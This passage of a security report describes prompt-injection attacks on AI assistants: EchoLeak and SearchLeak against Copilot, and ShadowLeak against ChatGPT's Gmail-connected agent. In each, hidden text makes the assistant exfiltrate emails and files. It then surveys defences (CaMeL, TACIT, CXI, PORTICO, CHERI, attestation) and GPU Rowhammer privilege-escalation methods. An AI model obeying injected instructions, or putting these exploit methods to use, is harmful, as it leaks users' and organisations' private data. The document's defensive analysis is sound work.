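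The permission checks did not stop the attack because the employee had the right to read the documents and Copilot was working for the employee. The safeguards that failed were a classifier that looks for injected instructions, a filter that removes outside links, and a list of addresses that the display software may contact, none of which controls who may read a document.

Reddy and Gujral call the result a full privilege escalation. It was one for the attacker, an outsider who obtained an employee's reading rights, but Copilot gained no permission it didn't already have. A permission system that checks for unauthorized reads would therefore have detected nothing unusual.

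Microsoft fixed the flaw on its own servers in May 2025, and the details became public on 11 June. More than 10,000 businesses had adopted Copilot by mid-2024, according to Reddy and Gujral, so many people were potentially exposed. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) notes that Microsoft knew of no attack on customers. The US cybersecurity agency CISA also listed no exploitation in its assessment, but it rated the attack as automatable and its technical impact as total (GCVE, 2025).

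### The same failure in 2026

A year later, researchers at Varonis, another security company, found a chain of three bugs in Copilot's search that they named SearchLeak. The Next Web reports that one click on a link to a genuine microsoft.com address could have exposed the victim's emails, calendar entries and indexed files. Daily Security Review's *CVE-2026-42824* points out that Copilot's search is supposed to cover a user's entire Microsoft 365 environment, which is why the attack could reach so much data.

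Microsoft's *M365 Copilot Information Disclosure Vulnerability* (2026), published on 4 June 2026, rates SearchLeak as critical and classes it as command injection. It records that Microsoft had already fixed the flaw and that nobody had exploited it. Two similar entries appeared between EchoLeak and SearchLeak. STAR Labs' copies of them, *CVE-2025-59252* (2025) and *CVE-2026-26133* (2026), describe command injection in Copilot that could disclose information, again with no exploitation. Four such flaws in about a year suggest that Microsoft has been closing particular routes while the underlying confusion remains.

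*Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* also describes ShadowLeak, a similar flaw in OpenAI's ChatGPT that affected the Deep Research agent when a user had connected it to Gmail. Researchers reported it to OpenAI in June 2025, and OpenAI fixed it in early August. An email with hidden instructions could make the agent look for sensitive messages and send their contents to an outside address. The agent sent them from OpenAI's servers, so the user's browser and the monitoring software on an employer's machines might have shown no trace. The lack of known attacks is therefore weaker evidence that nobody exploited such a flaw than it would be for a break-in on the employer's own network.

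### Why the deputy stays confusable

Programmers have dealt with a similar-looking problem in SQL injection, where an attacker types text into a web form and the database executes part of it as a command. The fix is the parameterised query, in which the program sends the command and the user's text separately, so the database can never interpret the text as a command. Web developers took years to adopt better practices, and successful attacks are now rare.

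In a December 2025 post, *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, David C, a technical director at the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, argues that comparing the two attacks is dangerous. Engineers can enforce the separation between commands and data in a database, but a language model has only a sequence of tokens, or fragments of text, from which it predicts the next one. Developers can mark some tokens as data and train the model to prioritize instructions, but the model still processes all tokens in the same way. He therefore calls the model an "inherently confusable deputy" and thinks prompt injection may never have a complete cure.

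Reddy and Gujral are more hopeful about marking. They suggest wrapping outside text in labels and telling the model never to obey anything between them, and they think a hard separation of trusted from untrusted content could have blocked EchoLeak. David C agrees that labels make attacks more difficult, but he warns against any product that claims to stop them. He seems to be right, because a label is just more text for the model to interpret, and a hard separation needs another program to enforce it.

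He recommends that designers use ordinary software to limit what the model can do, and passes on a simple rule from a discussion between Simon Willison and Baibhav Bista: when a model processes text from some party, its privileges should drop to those of that party. An assistant reading a stranger's email would then have a stranger's access to company files, which is normally none. If $u$ is the user and $w_1, \dots, w_n$ are the authors of the text in the model's input, the assistant may do only what lies in

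$$perm(u) \cap perm(w_1) \cap \dots \cap perm(w_n)$$

This rule limits the assistant to the permissions shared by everyone who wrote its input, much as the rule for group chats limits it to those shared by everyone who reads an answer. It has a similar drawback. A nurse often wants the assistant to compare a patient's form with the clinical notes, but once the assistant has read the form, the strict rule stops it from opening the notes unless the patient may read them too.

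### What the frequency figures count

*The Ten Most Critical Web Application Security Risks* (2025), from the Open Web Application Security Project (OWASP), ranks broken access control first, as did the 2021 edition. On average, 3.73% of the applications tested had one or more of the 40 kinds of weakness in the category. Contributors, mostly security companies, supplied data on more than 2.8 million applications.

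OWASP counts an application once for a weakness whether it has four instances or 4,000, so the figure measures how widespread the weaknesses are, not how many flaws exist or how often attackers use them. The ranking also considers how easily attackers can exploit a weakness and how much damage it can do, so cryptographic failures came fourth despite a slightly higher average of 3.80%. OWASP chooses eight of the ten categories from the data and two from a survey of practitioners, because automated tools can't find everything.

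OWASP's *Broken Access Control* (2021) reported an average incidence of 3.81%. The small fall since then is hard to interpret because the category has grown from 34 kinds of weakness to 40. In the 2021 data, contributors had tested 94% of applications for some form of broken access control, but far fewer had the flaw. Incidence varied widely, with a maximum of 55.97%.

Counts of access-control failures also depend on how flaws are classified. MITRE (2025), which maintains the standard list of weakness types, counted 219 flaws under improper privilege management in its 2025 data on publicly reported flaws. Including the more specific types under that heading would have raised the count to 633. Microsoft classes its Copilot flaws as command injection, so a count of access-control failures would probably omit them, even though they gave a stranger an employee's access.

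Severity ratings are also inconsistent. Microsoft gave EchoLeak 9.3 out of 10, while the US National Vulnerability Database gave it 7.5. SearchLeak scored 6.5, in the medium range, although Microsoft called it critical. None of these sources reports what share of AI agents in use an attacker could turn against their users.

### Keeping untrusted text away from the plan

The software around a model might be able to separate instructions from data when the model can't do so reliably. CaMeL, a system that researchers at Google and ETH Zurich published in 2025, divides the work between two models. One turns the user's request into a short program and never sees the untrusted text. The other extracts values from that text, such as a date, but can't call any tools. An ordinary interpreter runs the program, tracks where each value came from, and checks a policy before each tool call.

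Suppose the nurse asks the assistant to book the appointment a patient requested on the form. The program fetches the form, extracts the date and books the appointment. Text in the form can't add a step that emails somebody's notes, because the first model has already written the program.

AgentDojo is a collection of office and travel tasks with injected attacks. The revised CaMeL paper reports that the system completed 77% of these tasks with its security guarantees in force, compared with 84% for an undefended system. Some of the lost tasks are hard to recover because the user asks the agent to do whatever an email requests, which lets the email's author decide the plan. CaMeL also doesn't rule out false values. Someone can deliberately put the wrong date in a form, and the interpreter will use it if the policy allows any date.

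### Tracked capabilities

*Tracking Capabilities for Safer Agents* (Odersky, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) applies Hardy's remedy to the code an agent writes. In the paper's system, TACIT, the agent writes small Scala 3 programs instead of calling tools directly. The compiler records which capabilities each value in a program can use. If a program would exceed its authority, the compiler rejects it before it runs.

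The agent receives files from designated secret folders in a sealed wrapper. It can apply a function to the contents only if the function has no side effects, meaning that it returns a result and does nothing else, such as writing a file or contacting a network. The result stays in the wrapper. If the agent prints it, the user sees the real text on her screen, but the cloud-hosted model that runs the agent receives only a placeholder. A second model, which the organisation trusts, can summarise the contents, and its summary is also returned in a wrapper.

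Odersky and colleagues tested two models on a software project that contained secret keys and documents. For each model, they ran 120 trials that combined 12 ordinary tasks with 10 injected attacks, and 11 more in which the user tried to obtain secrets, openly or under a pretext. The table gives the share of trials in which no secret appeared in the agent's output.

| Model and type of trial | With the wrapper | Without it |
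|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6, injected text | 100% | 100% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6, malicious user | 100% | 81.8% |
| MiniMax M2.5, injected text | 100% | 97.5% |
| MiniMax M2.5, malicious user | 100% | 27.3% |

The last column shows how much depends on the model when nothing else protects the data. The gap is widest in the malicious-user trials, but with only 11 of those per model, the percentages are rough. The perfect scores come from a test with 131 trials, which can't rule out a rare leak. They matter less than the reason for them, which is that the compiler rejects a whole class of programs whatever the model does.

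The safety measures did little to reduce the models' ability to do useful work. With the wrapper, Claude Sonnet 4.6 completed 99.2% of the tasks and MiniMax M2.5 completed 90.0%, both higher than without it. On simulated customer-service tasks, three models scored 0.8 to 3.7 percentage points higher when they wrote Scala than when they called tools in the usual way. MiniMax M2.5 did slightly worse on repairing real software, at 41.7% against 43.3%.

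The researchers also ran TACIT on AgentDojo, where it blocked all but one injection and completed a share of tasks comparable to CaMeL's. They argue that systems like CaMeL lose the record of where a value came from once it enters the model's conversation as ordinary text, and that TACIT avoids this by keeping secrets out of the conversation. This protects only data that somebody has marked as secret, so if the hospital leaves a folder of notes off the list, the agent receives those notes as plain text.

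Odersky and colleagues also leave timing leaks out of scope. An agent could reveal one bit about a secret by making a computation take longer when the answer to a yes-or-no question about it is yes. The compiler also doesn't check outside programs that the agent starts, so the researchers recommend a short list of permitted commands and a sandbox, an environment that limits what a program can reach.

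### Evidence without authority

Untrusted text is often useful as evidence. An error log can tell a coding agent which file is broken, but it shouldn't decide which command the agent runs or whether a change has approval. Santos-Grueiro (2026), in *Context-to-Execution Integrity for LLM Agents*, calls the failure to keep these apart "authority laundering". His system, CXI, checks each part of a proposed action separately. If $W$ is text that an attacker could have written, $X$ a part of the action that needs protection, and $D$ a value that trusted code has validated for that exact use, the rule is

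$$W \not\to X \quad \text{unless} \quad W \to D \to X$$

In the hospital, a patient's form could supply a validated appointment date, but it couldn't determine which tool the agent used, who received a message or what the approval field contained. The whole action also needs permission, because an attacker might otherwise make the agent repeat a legitimate step.

In 400 trials with a coding agent, CXI recorded no action that escaped its checks, but the agent safely completed only 231 tasks, so a secure gate doesn't guarantee useful work. CXI also relies on someone having correctly identified every part of an action that can have an effect. EchoLeak shows how hard that is, because the leak happened when software displayed an answer, not when Copilot called a tool. CXI's policy covers fields that can trigger such a display, but only where the designer has put the display under the gate's control.

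### Taking authority back after each task

*Lingering Authority* (Santos-Grueiro, 2026) proposes PORTICO, a reference monitor meant to stop a coding agent's authority from building up over a session. Before work starts, a written contract specifies what the agent may use immediately, what it may request later and which event ends each temporary grant. If the agent needs a second source file to finish a change, PORTICO issues a handle, a token that works only for that file and that operation. When the tests pass, PORTICO withdraws the handle and refuses any reuse. The agent can't regain access by giving a reason, because a new grant requires a new event from a trusted source, such as a person's approval.

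Santos-Grueiro isolated the effect of withdrawing permissions by comparing PORTICO with a system that made the same grants at the same moments but never revoked them. Both completed the same tasks. PORTICO then refused all 10 attempts to use an expired grant, while the other system allowed all 10. In a separate test, PORTICO blocked all six attempts to write to files after access should have ended, and the other system allowed all six. These results confirm that the mechanism works as designed, but they don't measure how often agents misuse old permissions in ordinary work.

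When Santos-Grueiro let the agent see a wide range of possible actions but kept the same rules on what it could carry out, the number of proposals that the monitor blocked rose from 67 to 84 over four trials. In this small sample, the agent tried more forbidden actions when it saw more options.

PORTICO doesn't protect a file while a grant is active, so an instruction injected during that time can still make the agent misuse the file. After the grant ends, whatever the agent has read stays in the model's input, as it does when a token expires.

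CaMeL, TACIT, CXI and PORTICO all address the confused deputy or the excessive grant, but they do little about the other four kinds of failure. Each can judge only the actions that pass through it, so a shared service like the one behind ChatGPT's containers would provide a way around it unless a designer had listed that service. A thief who uses a stolen token on another computer also bypasses the monitor. Santos-Grueiro excludes compromised kernels from PORTICO's guarantees, and TACIT depends on its compiler, its capability library and the software that runs the approved code. An administrator who can edit PORTICO's contract or TACIT's list of secret folders can give an agent access to the data without breaking either system.

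## Memory protection and capability processors

PORTICO, TACIT and the other monitors are programs that keep their rules in the computer's memory, so any program that could write to that memory could change the rules. Processors guard against this by checking every memory access in hardware, which makes memory protection the closest thing in an ordinary computer to Anderson's reference monitor. But software still writes the tables used for these checks, and researchers have shown that a program can corrupt those tables through faults in the memory chips.

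### How a processor checks a memory access

A processor has at least two modes. In kernel mode, which is for the core of the operating system, code may use every instruction. In user mode, where ordinary programs run, the processor blocks any instruction that would change the memory protection. A program that needs the operating system, such as to open a file, makes a system call. This switches the processor to kernel mode and jumps to an entry point that the operating system set in advance, so the program can't keep running its own code in kernel mode.

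Each program uses virtual addresses, which have their own numbering. A circuit called the memory management unit (MMU) translates them into physical addresses using the program's page table. Suppose pages are 4,096 bytes long, or 0x1000 in hexadecimal, and the hospital's fetching program reads virtual address 0x5A10, which is position 0xA10 in page 5. If the table maps page 5 to physical page 0x82 and allows only read access, the MMU reads physical address 0x82A10. If the program tries to write there, or uses a page with no entry, the processor stops the access and switches to the operating system.

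Two programs can both use address 0x5A10 without accessing the same memory, because their page tables map it to different physical pages. A program cannot address a page that its own table doesn't list. The operating system's kernel writes the tables, so protecting data from the kernel requires another mechanism, such as memory encryption.

The MMU also doesn't isolate parts of a program from each other. If the fetching program loads notes from both wards and uses an outside library to convert documents, the library runs under the program's page table, so it can read all the notes.

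Devices need a separate check because a network card or a graphics processor (GPU) can read and write main memory without going through the MMU. The input-output memory management unit (IOMMU) checks these accesses against its own tables, which the operating system also writes. When the IOMMU is off, a hijacked device may be able to reach any page. *GPUThor* (Lin, Qu and colleagues, 2026), a study of attacks on GPU memory, reports that the IOMMU is commonly off by default on Ubuntu, a widely used version of Linux.

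### The same check on a GPU

Large language models usually run on GPUs, so a nurse's question and the notes fetched for it end up in GPU memory. *GPUBreach* (Lin, Yan and colleagues, 2026) describes how NVIDIA's GPUs protect that memory. Each process, or running program, has its own virtual addresses, which the GPU's memory management unit (MMU) translates using that process's page tables. Each table entry holds a physical page number and several flags, including one that makes the page read-only. Another field specifies whether the page is in the GPU's memory or the computer's main memory. A GPU page table can therefore also lead to main memory, with the IOMMU as the remaining check.

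An ordinary GPU program can't edit these page tables. NVIDIA's driver, which runs in kernel mode on the main processor, writes them. The trusted computing base for GPU memory therefore includes the driver, along with the firmware on a small management processor inside the GPU. The driver keeps the tables in GPU memory, on the same chips as ordinary programs' data.

GPU page tables isolate processes from each other, but they don't separate users who share a process. If all the hospital's nurses share one copy of its model, that copy is a single process, and the same page tables map the notes from both wards.

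### CHERI puts the permission in the pointer

Attaching permissions to each pointer, the value a program uses to refer to a place in memory, allows a finer check. On a conventional processor a pointer is only a number, so a malicious library can compute any number and try it as an address. CHERI (Capability Hardware Enhanced RISC Instructions), a processor extension from the University of Cambridge and SRI International, replaces pointers with capabilities much like the ones Hardy wanted for Tymshare's compiler. Each capability contains an address, a lower and an upper bound, and a list of permissions. It also has a validity tag, one bit that the hardware stores separately, where ordinary instructions can't set it.

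*CHERI under Fault Injection* (Schreyer, 2026) lists the checks that the processor makes before each access. The tag must be set, the permissions must include the operation, the address must lie within the bounds, and the capability must be unsealed. A program can pass a sealed capability around but cannot use or alter it until code with the matching authority unseals it.

A program can create a capability only by deriving it from one it already has, and the new one can never exceed its parent. If the parent covers addresses from $b$ up to but not including $t$, with permissions $P$, then a child with bounds $b'$ and $t'$ and permissions $P'$ must satisfy

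$$b \le b' \le t' \le t \quad \text{and} \quad P' \subseteq P$$

*AI Identity* proposed much the same rule for agents that delegate to other agents, but in CHERI a circuit enforces it every time one capability is derived from another.

Suppose the fetching program keeps notes at addresses 0x4000 to 0x5000 and has a capability to read and write that region. One patient's note occupies 0x4200 to 0x42FF, and an outside library has to format it. The program derives a read-only capability for those 256 bytes and passes it to the library.

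| What the library tries | Result |
|---|---|
| Read address 0x42F0 | Allowed |
| Read address 0x4300, where the next patient's note begins | Blocked, outside the bounds |
| Write to address 0x4210 | Blocked, no permission to write |
| Move the lower bound down to 0x4000 | The new capability has no valid tag |
| Write the bytes of a wider capability as ordinary data, then use them | Blocked, no valid tag |

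CHERI compresses the bounds to save space, so they aren't always exact. In the version Schreyer describes, they take up 27 bits. A region shorter than 4,096 bytes can begin and end at any byte, but a one-megabyte region must begin and end at multiples of 2,048 bytes. Software has to leave padding around large objects, or a capability for one object will cover part of its neighbour.

Revoking a capability is harder than granting one because copies may be anywhere in memory. CheriBSD, a version of the FreeBSD operating system for CHERI processors, quarantines freed memory and marks it in a table called the revocation bitmap. It periodically sweeps memory and clears the tag of every capability that points to a marked region, so an old capability still works until the sweep.

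CHERI's main practical attraction is that developers can recompile existing C and C++ programs for it with few or no changes, but hardware that supports it is scarce. Schreyer's July 2026 thesis names two prominent implementations. One is Morello, a server-class research prototype that Arm delivered in 2021. The other is CHERIoT, a Microsoft Research design for the small processors in embedded devices. Neither is a GPU, so even a hospital with a Morello board could use CHERI to protect only the programs around its language model, not the model's own memory on the GPU.

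### When software hands out too much

The processor enforces whatever capabilities a program holds, so protection depends on which ones each part of the program can obtain. Guzairov, Potanin and colleagues (2026) tested this on Morello boards in *A Security Analysis of CheriBSD and Morello Linux*. They assumed that a developer had unknowingly included a malicious library in a program. The library runs in a compartment, a part of the program that should have capabilities only for its own code and data. It can call shared functions, such as memory allocation, but has no special rights in the operating system. The attacker's aim is to use the library to reach a secret in the main program.

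The researchers worked out everything the library could reach, directly or through further capabilities stored in memory it could read. If the compartment were sound, none of it would be private to the rest of the program, but they found four leaks.

| What leaked capabilities | Morello Linux | CheriBSD with its protections on |
|---|---|---|
| Old data on a stack that the library shared with the main program | leak | no leak |
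| The record returned by the function that loads libraries | leak | leak |
| Released memory that nobody had cleared | leak | leak |
| Old capabilities to memory that the program later reused | leak | no leak |

The second leak was the most serious on CheriBSD. The library-loading function returns a record that callers should treat only as a reference, but the record contained capabilities for every loaded library and the main program. In a demonstration with compartments active, the malicious library used the record to read a private encryption key that the main program generated. On Morello Linux, an official example program sealed its secret correctly but left the capability to unseal it in old stack data, where the library found it.

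All these accesses passed CHERI's checks because the capabilities were genuine. Guzairov and colleagues blame the operating systems, compilers and linkers rather than the architecture. The evidence supports them, though they assumed from the start that the hardware was sound. The failure resembles granting too much access in a permission system. The fixes are also made in software, for example by sealing the record before returning it and clearing memory before reusing it.

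The demonstration has limits because the library could call the loader and the memory allocator, which a stricter design could withhold, and the researchers used a debugger to learn roughly where the key was. CheriBSD's compartment feature is also still experimental. But a leak between compartments does more damage than one between separate processes. A pointer leaked from one ordinary process is useless in another, which has a different page table, whereas a leaked capability works for any code in the same process. This risk is the tradeoff for faster sharing, since one compartment can give another access to a few bytes by passing a capability instead of sharing a whole page.

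### When the chip itself makes a mistake

Schreyer examined the opposite case, in which the software grants the right capabilities but the hardware fails. For her master's thesis, carried out at Ericsson, she used a program that emulates a CHERI processor, so she could introduce faults at exact places and repeat each experiment. Some faults flipped bits in memory, and others made the processor skip a check but still carry out the access. An attacker with a real chip might cause such faults with a laser or by disturbing the power supply.

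| Attack | Targeted faults | What the bit flips changed |
|---|---|---|
| Using a forged pointer | 1 | the validity tag |
| Writing past the end of a buffer | 1 | the bounds |
| Overwriting a variable that controls a decision | 1 | the bounds |
| Redirecting the program to other code | 1 or 2 | the bounds, and in one version the tag |
| Using memory after its release | 1 | the revocation bitmap |

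A more elaborate attack, which chained many overwritten variables, failed. Each capability on a 64-bit CHERI processor takes 16 bytes, so the capabilities the attack had to overwrite occupied more space than its input could cover. Even on a 32-bit design, the attack would have needed new tags for at least eight capabilities.

These counts are lower limits because the emulator put every fault exactly where Schreyer wanted it, and she assumed an attacker who knew the source code and memory layout, with the usual address randomisation switched off. CHERI's designers exclude physical attacks from their guarantees, so the thesis doesn't contradict their claims. CHERI still makes attacks harder, since each of Schreyer's attacks needed at least one well-aimed fault, while bugs like these can be exploitable on a conventional processor without any.

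Causing faults with a laser requires the fourth kind of attacker, who has physical access. Rowhammer can let the second kind, who only runs code on the machine, cause similar faults.

### Rowhammer and GPU page tables

Memory chips store each bit as a small electric charge, which leaks away unless the chip refreshes it. GDDR6, the memory on many graphics cards, refreshes every row within 32 milliseconds. Each time a program makes the chip open a row, the neighbouring rows lose a little charge. On the cards that Lin, Qu and colleagues tested, 12,300 to 15,800 openings could be enough to flip a bit nearby. Manufacturers build in a defence that detects heavily used rows and refreshes their neighbours early, but it can track only a limited number of rows, and attackers have found access patterns that evade it.

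A flipped bit in a page table can redirect a program's memory accesses. In the fetching program example, the entry for page 5 contained physical page 0x82. Changing one bit turns 0x82 into 0x92, and the MMU then translates address 0x5A10 to 0x92A10, which may belong to another program. The MMU still checks the access, but it uses the corrupted entry. In 1972 Anderson could set hardware faults aside as a few isolated incidents, but Rowhammer lets an unprivileged program cause them deliberately.

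Researchers first showed Rowhammer on a discrete GPU in 2025, with an attack called GPUHammer that reduced the accuracy of AI models by corrupting their weights. *GPUBreach* went further and targeted page tables. The attacker could run ordinary GPU code on an NVIDIA RTX A6000, a workstation card with GDDR6 memory, and error correction was off. This setting is realistic because error correction can slow such cards by up to 10% and uses about 6% of their memory. Two cloud providers offered similar cards with it off by default.

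The attacker's program corrupted an entry in its own page table so that the entry pointed to another part of the table. It could then rewrite its own mappings and read or change any data in GPU memory. In demonstrations on a GPU shared by several processes, the program stole secret keys from one of NVIDIA's encryption libraries and copied a language model's weights. It also cut the accuracy of image and other models from as high as 80% to zero by altering a single branch in a shared code library.

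The program also became root, the Linux account with full control of a machine, even though the IOMMU was on. The IOMMU has to let the GPU write to some data that the driver keeps in main memory, and the driver did not check that data before using it. False values there made the driver write outside its own buffers, into the memory of the operating system's core. *GDDRHammer*, the paper on an earlier attack, had said that enabling the IOMMU could help, according to Sims in *New Rowhammer attack can grant kernel-level control on Nvidia workstation GPUs*. That advice works against attacks that need direct access to main memory, but not against one that goes through the driver.

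### What error correction stops

Error correction stores extra bits with each block of data. On these NVIDIA cards, as far as the researchers could infer, one extra byte protects every 16 bytes. The scheme can repair one wrong bit in a block and detect two, but three may look like a single error, and the card then makes the wrong repair. Error correction stopped earlier GPU attacks because they caused so few bit flips that two rarely fell in the same block.

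In *GPUThor*, Lin, Qu and colleagues measured about 72,000 to 377,000 bit flips per gigabyte on four NVIDIA workstation cards, the RTX A4000, A4500, A5000 and A6000, with error correction off. The best earlier GPU attack had reached 758, while attacks on the main memory of ordinary computers have reached 550,000. The full attack on page tables took about a minute, whereas it could take almost 22 hours with the GPUHammer method.

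Those rates don't apply to a card with error correction on. The researchers could test that setting only on the A6000, because their cloud provider didn't let them enable it on the other three. Across four banks (sections) of the card's memory, they recorded 94 errors that the card detected but couldn't repair, and one that it miscorrected without detecting the mistake. The detected errors occurred about once an hour, and each stopped every program on the GPU until a reset.

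Some errors also gave the attacker control. After detecting an error, the card kept running for about 10 milliseconds, long enough for a program to use a corrupted page table. The accompanying table lists the conditions under which a program on the A6000 gained root access.

| Attack | Error correction | IOMMU |
|---|---|---|
| GPUBreach | off | on |
| GPUThor, with a detected error | on | off |
| GPUThor, with the unnoticed error | on | on |

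The last row is the most alarming but has the least evidence, a single error on a single card. The attack with a detected error could use more of the errors, 26 of the 94, but it also assumed that the attacker had learned a memory address in the operating system by other means. Error correction slowed the attack a great deal but did not rule it out. With error correction on, the preparation took four days and the final stage took under two minutes.

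### Server GPUs and NVIDIA's response

All these results come from workstation cards with GDDR6. Most large data-centre GPUs use high-bandwidth memory (HBM), which stacks memory chips next to the processor. Lin, Qu and colleagues tried their attack on one such GPU, the A30, and found no bit flips. They also found none on several newer cards without HBM, including the L4 and L40. As of early October 2026, no Rowhammer attack on a server GPU with HBM seems to have been published.

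That is encouraging but weak evidence of safety. The test covered one gigabyte of memory on each card and used patterns developed for a different kind of memory. The researchers say that the other cards may lack the weakness, or that more sophisticated patterns may expose it. Server GPUs can confine a detected error to the program that triggered it, which would limit the crashes. However, an undetected triple error could still corrupt a page table if somebody found a way to cause one.

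NVIDIA's *Security Notice* (2025) called Rowhammer an industry-wide problem with memory chips, and the company's main advice that year was to turn on error correction. The Toronto group reported GPUThor to NVIDIA on 29 April 2026. The Next Web's *GPUThor breaks the error correction Nvidia recommended against Rowhammer* says that NVIDIA issued a new notice on 21 August and that the exploit code will become public on 15 November. In early September, TechRadar's *Another Rowhammer attack has been detected* (2026) reported that there was still no patch.

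OffSeq's *New GPUThor attack defeats NVIDIA ECC protection for root access* summarises the new advice, which is to use error correction and the IOMMU together, monitor the card's error reports, and restrict untrusted workloads. Using both protections is sensible because the only demonstrated route to root is then the rare error that goes unnoticed. Monitoring the reports should also help, because an attack that crashes the GPU every hour is hard to miss, although the counter of corrected errors becomes unreliable after a few thousand.

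Restricting untrusted workloads is harder when the workload is an AI agent. An agent that writes and runs its own GPU programs has all the access these attacks require, and text from a stranger may influence what it writes. The hospital could run such an agent on a separate machine with no patient data, and deny the assistant that reads the notes permission to run code on the GPU.

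## Encrypted execution and keys released by attestation

If the hospital rents that separate machine from a cloud company, the company's staff control the hypervisor, a program beneath the operating system that divides one computer into several virtual machines, each with its own operating system. The hypervisor assigns physical memory to each virtual machine, so on an ordinary server anyone who controls it can read a nurse's question and the notes the assistant fetched to answer it. Cloud companies guard against misuse with background checks and access audits, but Asad, McClurg and Woodhead (2026) point out in the technical primer *AMD SEV-SNP* that these administrative controls do not limit what the hypervisor can do.

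Confidential computing aims to remove the hypervisor from the trusted computing base by making the whole virtual machine a trusted execution environment. The data owner can then withhold the decryption key until the chip's attestation passes a check.

### From a new virtual machine to a released key

Suppose the hospital stores its notes in encrypted form on the cloud company's disks. A key service, a small program on the hospital's own premises, holds the key to them. With SEV-SNP, AMD's version of the technology, the assistant could get that key as follows:

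1. **Memory key.** The AMD Secure Processor, a small separate processor on the same chip, generates a random encryption key for the new virtual machine and loads it into the memory controller. The hypervisor can't read it.
2. **Measurement.** While the hypervisor loads the virtual machine's first pages of memory, the secure processor computes a fingerprint of them.
3. **Encrypted execution.** The virtual machine starts. Its data is readable inside the processor chip, and the memory controller encrypts it on the way out to the memory chips.
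4. **Report.** Software in the virtual machine creates a key pair for an encrypted connection and asks the secure processor for an attestation report. The report contains the fingerprint, the firmware versions and 64 bytes that the virtual machine supplies. Here those bytes are a hash of the connection's public key and a random number that the key service has just sent.
5. **Signature.** The secure processor signs the report with a key derived from secrets that AMD put into that chip during manufacture.
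6. **Check.** The key service verifies the signature through a chain of certificates that leads back to AMD, then compares the contents of the report with what it expects.
7. **Release.** The key service sends the notes key over the encrypted connection. The hypervisor carries the message but can't read it.

The fingerprint in step 2 is a chain of hashes. A hash function turns any input into a short value that changes completely if one byte of the input changes, and nobody can work backwards from the value to the input. If page $p_i$ goes to address $a_i$ with type $t_i$ and permissions $q_i$, the secure processor updates the fingerprint $d$ by

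$$d_i = H(d_{i-1},\ H(p_i),\ a_i,\ t_i,\ q_i)$$

The final value $d_n$ is the measurement. Since each value includes the one before it, loading the same pages in a different order gives a different measurement.

The measurement usually covers the virtual machine's firmware, its operating system kernel, a small initial file system and the processor's initial state. It doesn't directly cover anything the virtual machine loads later from a disk or a network. That probably includes the hospital's language model, because its weights are too large to load at the start. The measurement covers the weights indirectly only if the measured operating system checks them, for example by refusing any disk block that doesn't match a hash it already has.

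Encrypting memory doesn't stop the hypervisor from giving the virtual machine an old copy of a page or making two addresses lead to the same page, because neither requires decrypting anything. SEV-SNP therefore keeps a table of which virtual machine owns each physical page, and the hardware checks it on every relevant memory access.

### What the key service has to check

A valid signature proves only that the report came from a genuine AMD chip. The cloud company could start a modified assistant on such a chip and get an equally valid signature for it. The key service should release the key only if the whole of this condition holds:

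$$\text{valid signature} \ \wedge\ d_n \in M \ \wedge\ v \ge v_{\min} \ \wedge\ r = H(pk, c) \ \wedge\ \text{debugging off}$$

$M$ is the hospital's list of approved measurements. The firmware version $v$ must be at least $v_{\min}$, because older firmware may have known flaws. The 64 bytes from the virtual machine, $r$, must match the connection's public key $pk$ and the random number $c$. The random number stops someone from replaying an old report, and the public key is meant to show that the connection ends inside the measured virtual machine.

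The hospital has to compute each expected measurement in $M$ in advance, which requires every build of the same software to be byte-for-byte identical. Asad and colleagues warn that one timestamp in one file changes the result. Every update to the assistant's measured software adds a new value to $M$, so somebody at the hospital edits the list regularly. Anyone who can edit the list can have the key released to any program.

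In this arrangement, circuits keep the memory unreadable and a secret inside the chip makes the attestation report hard to forge, but an ordinary program on the hospital's premises controls whether the key is released. The cloud company's software can't change or skip that check, though the hospital's own software can.

### Intel's and NVIDIA's versions

Intel's equivalent, TDX, signs the report differently. *Proof of Cloud* (Rezabek, Kilbourn and colleagues, 2025) describes two Intel programs that run in enclaves, which are smaller protected areas on the same machine. One enclave signs the report. The other certifies that enclave's signing key with a provisioning certification key, which is specific to the machine and certified by Intel. Anyone who obtains the provisioning certification key can certify a signing key of their own.

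TDX also has four registers in which a virtual machine can record software it loads after starting. According to Rezabek and colleagues, SEV-SNP has nothing comparable, so an AMD virtual machine has to use its own measured software to track what it loads later.

The GPU that runs the language model is outside the main processor's protection. *PAL*M* (Chantasantitam, Caulfield and colleagues, 2026), a system for proving facts about AI models, combines a TDX virtual machine with an NVIDIA H100. The H100 measures its own configuration, including its firmware and whether its confidential computing mode is on, and issues a token that attests to the result. The GPU isn't trusted by default, so the virtual machine must check this token before sending the GPU any notes. The virtual machine also includes the token in the evidence for its own report, so that an outsider can check both chips.

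| Technology | What it protects | What it measures |
|---|---|---|
| AMD SEV-SNP | A whole virtual machine | Contents of memory at launch |
| Intel TDX | A whole virtual machine | Contents at launch, and later software that the virtual machine records |
| NVIDIA H100 in confidential mode | The work a protected virtual machine sends to the GPU | The GPU's firmware and settings |

### Hardware security modules

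A hardware security module is a tamper-resistant device that stores keys and uses them internally. A program sends it data to sign or decrypt and gets back the result, but never the key. According to Asad and colleagues, AMD keeps its root key in such modules and uses it only to sign the intermediate key for each processor family.

The hospital could keep the master key for its notes in one of these modules. A thief who broke into the key service then couldn't copy the key, although he could still use the module to decrypt data for as long as he had access. But the module doesn't run the language model. The assistant needs readable text, so once the module has helped decrypt a note, the note's security depends on the computer that receives it. A hospital might sensibly use a security module in the key service and a trusted execution environment for the assistant.

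### Which attackers this excludes

Encrypted execution changes the position of only one of the hospital's four attackers, the host administrator. He can still read and write the machine's memory, pause the assistant or copy its entire state to disk, but the data he gets is encrypted. Researchers had shown that patterns in the encrypted bytes revealed information, so recent AMD chips can hide those bytes from the hypervisor too. The administrator can still switch the assistant off and observe when it communicates and how long its operations take. Neither AMD nor Intel promises that such side channels reveal nothing.

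Encrypted execution and attestation do not stop an attacker who only supplies text. A patient's online form reaches the hospital's assistant through the normal route, and the processor decrypts it for the model like any other input. If the form contains an injected instruction, attestation will correctly show that the approved assistant is running, even as that assistant obeys the instruction. An attack like EchoLeak could therefore succeed on a machine that passes attestation.

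Code running under the AI's account is also inside the protected area, where the notes are readable. If the assistant downloads a malicious package an hour after it starts, a new attestation report would still contain the approved value, because the measurement describes the machine at launch.

An attacker who removes the memory chips and reads them elsewhere finds encrypted data. But manufacturers don't promise to stop an attacker who attaches a device between the processor and the memory of a running machine, and this exclusion turned out to matter in 2025.

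### TEE.fail and physical access

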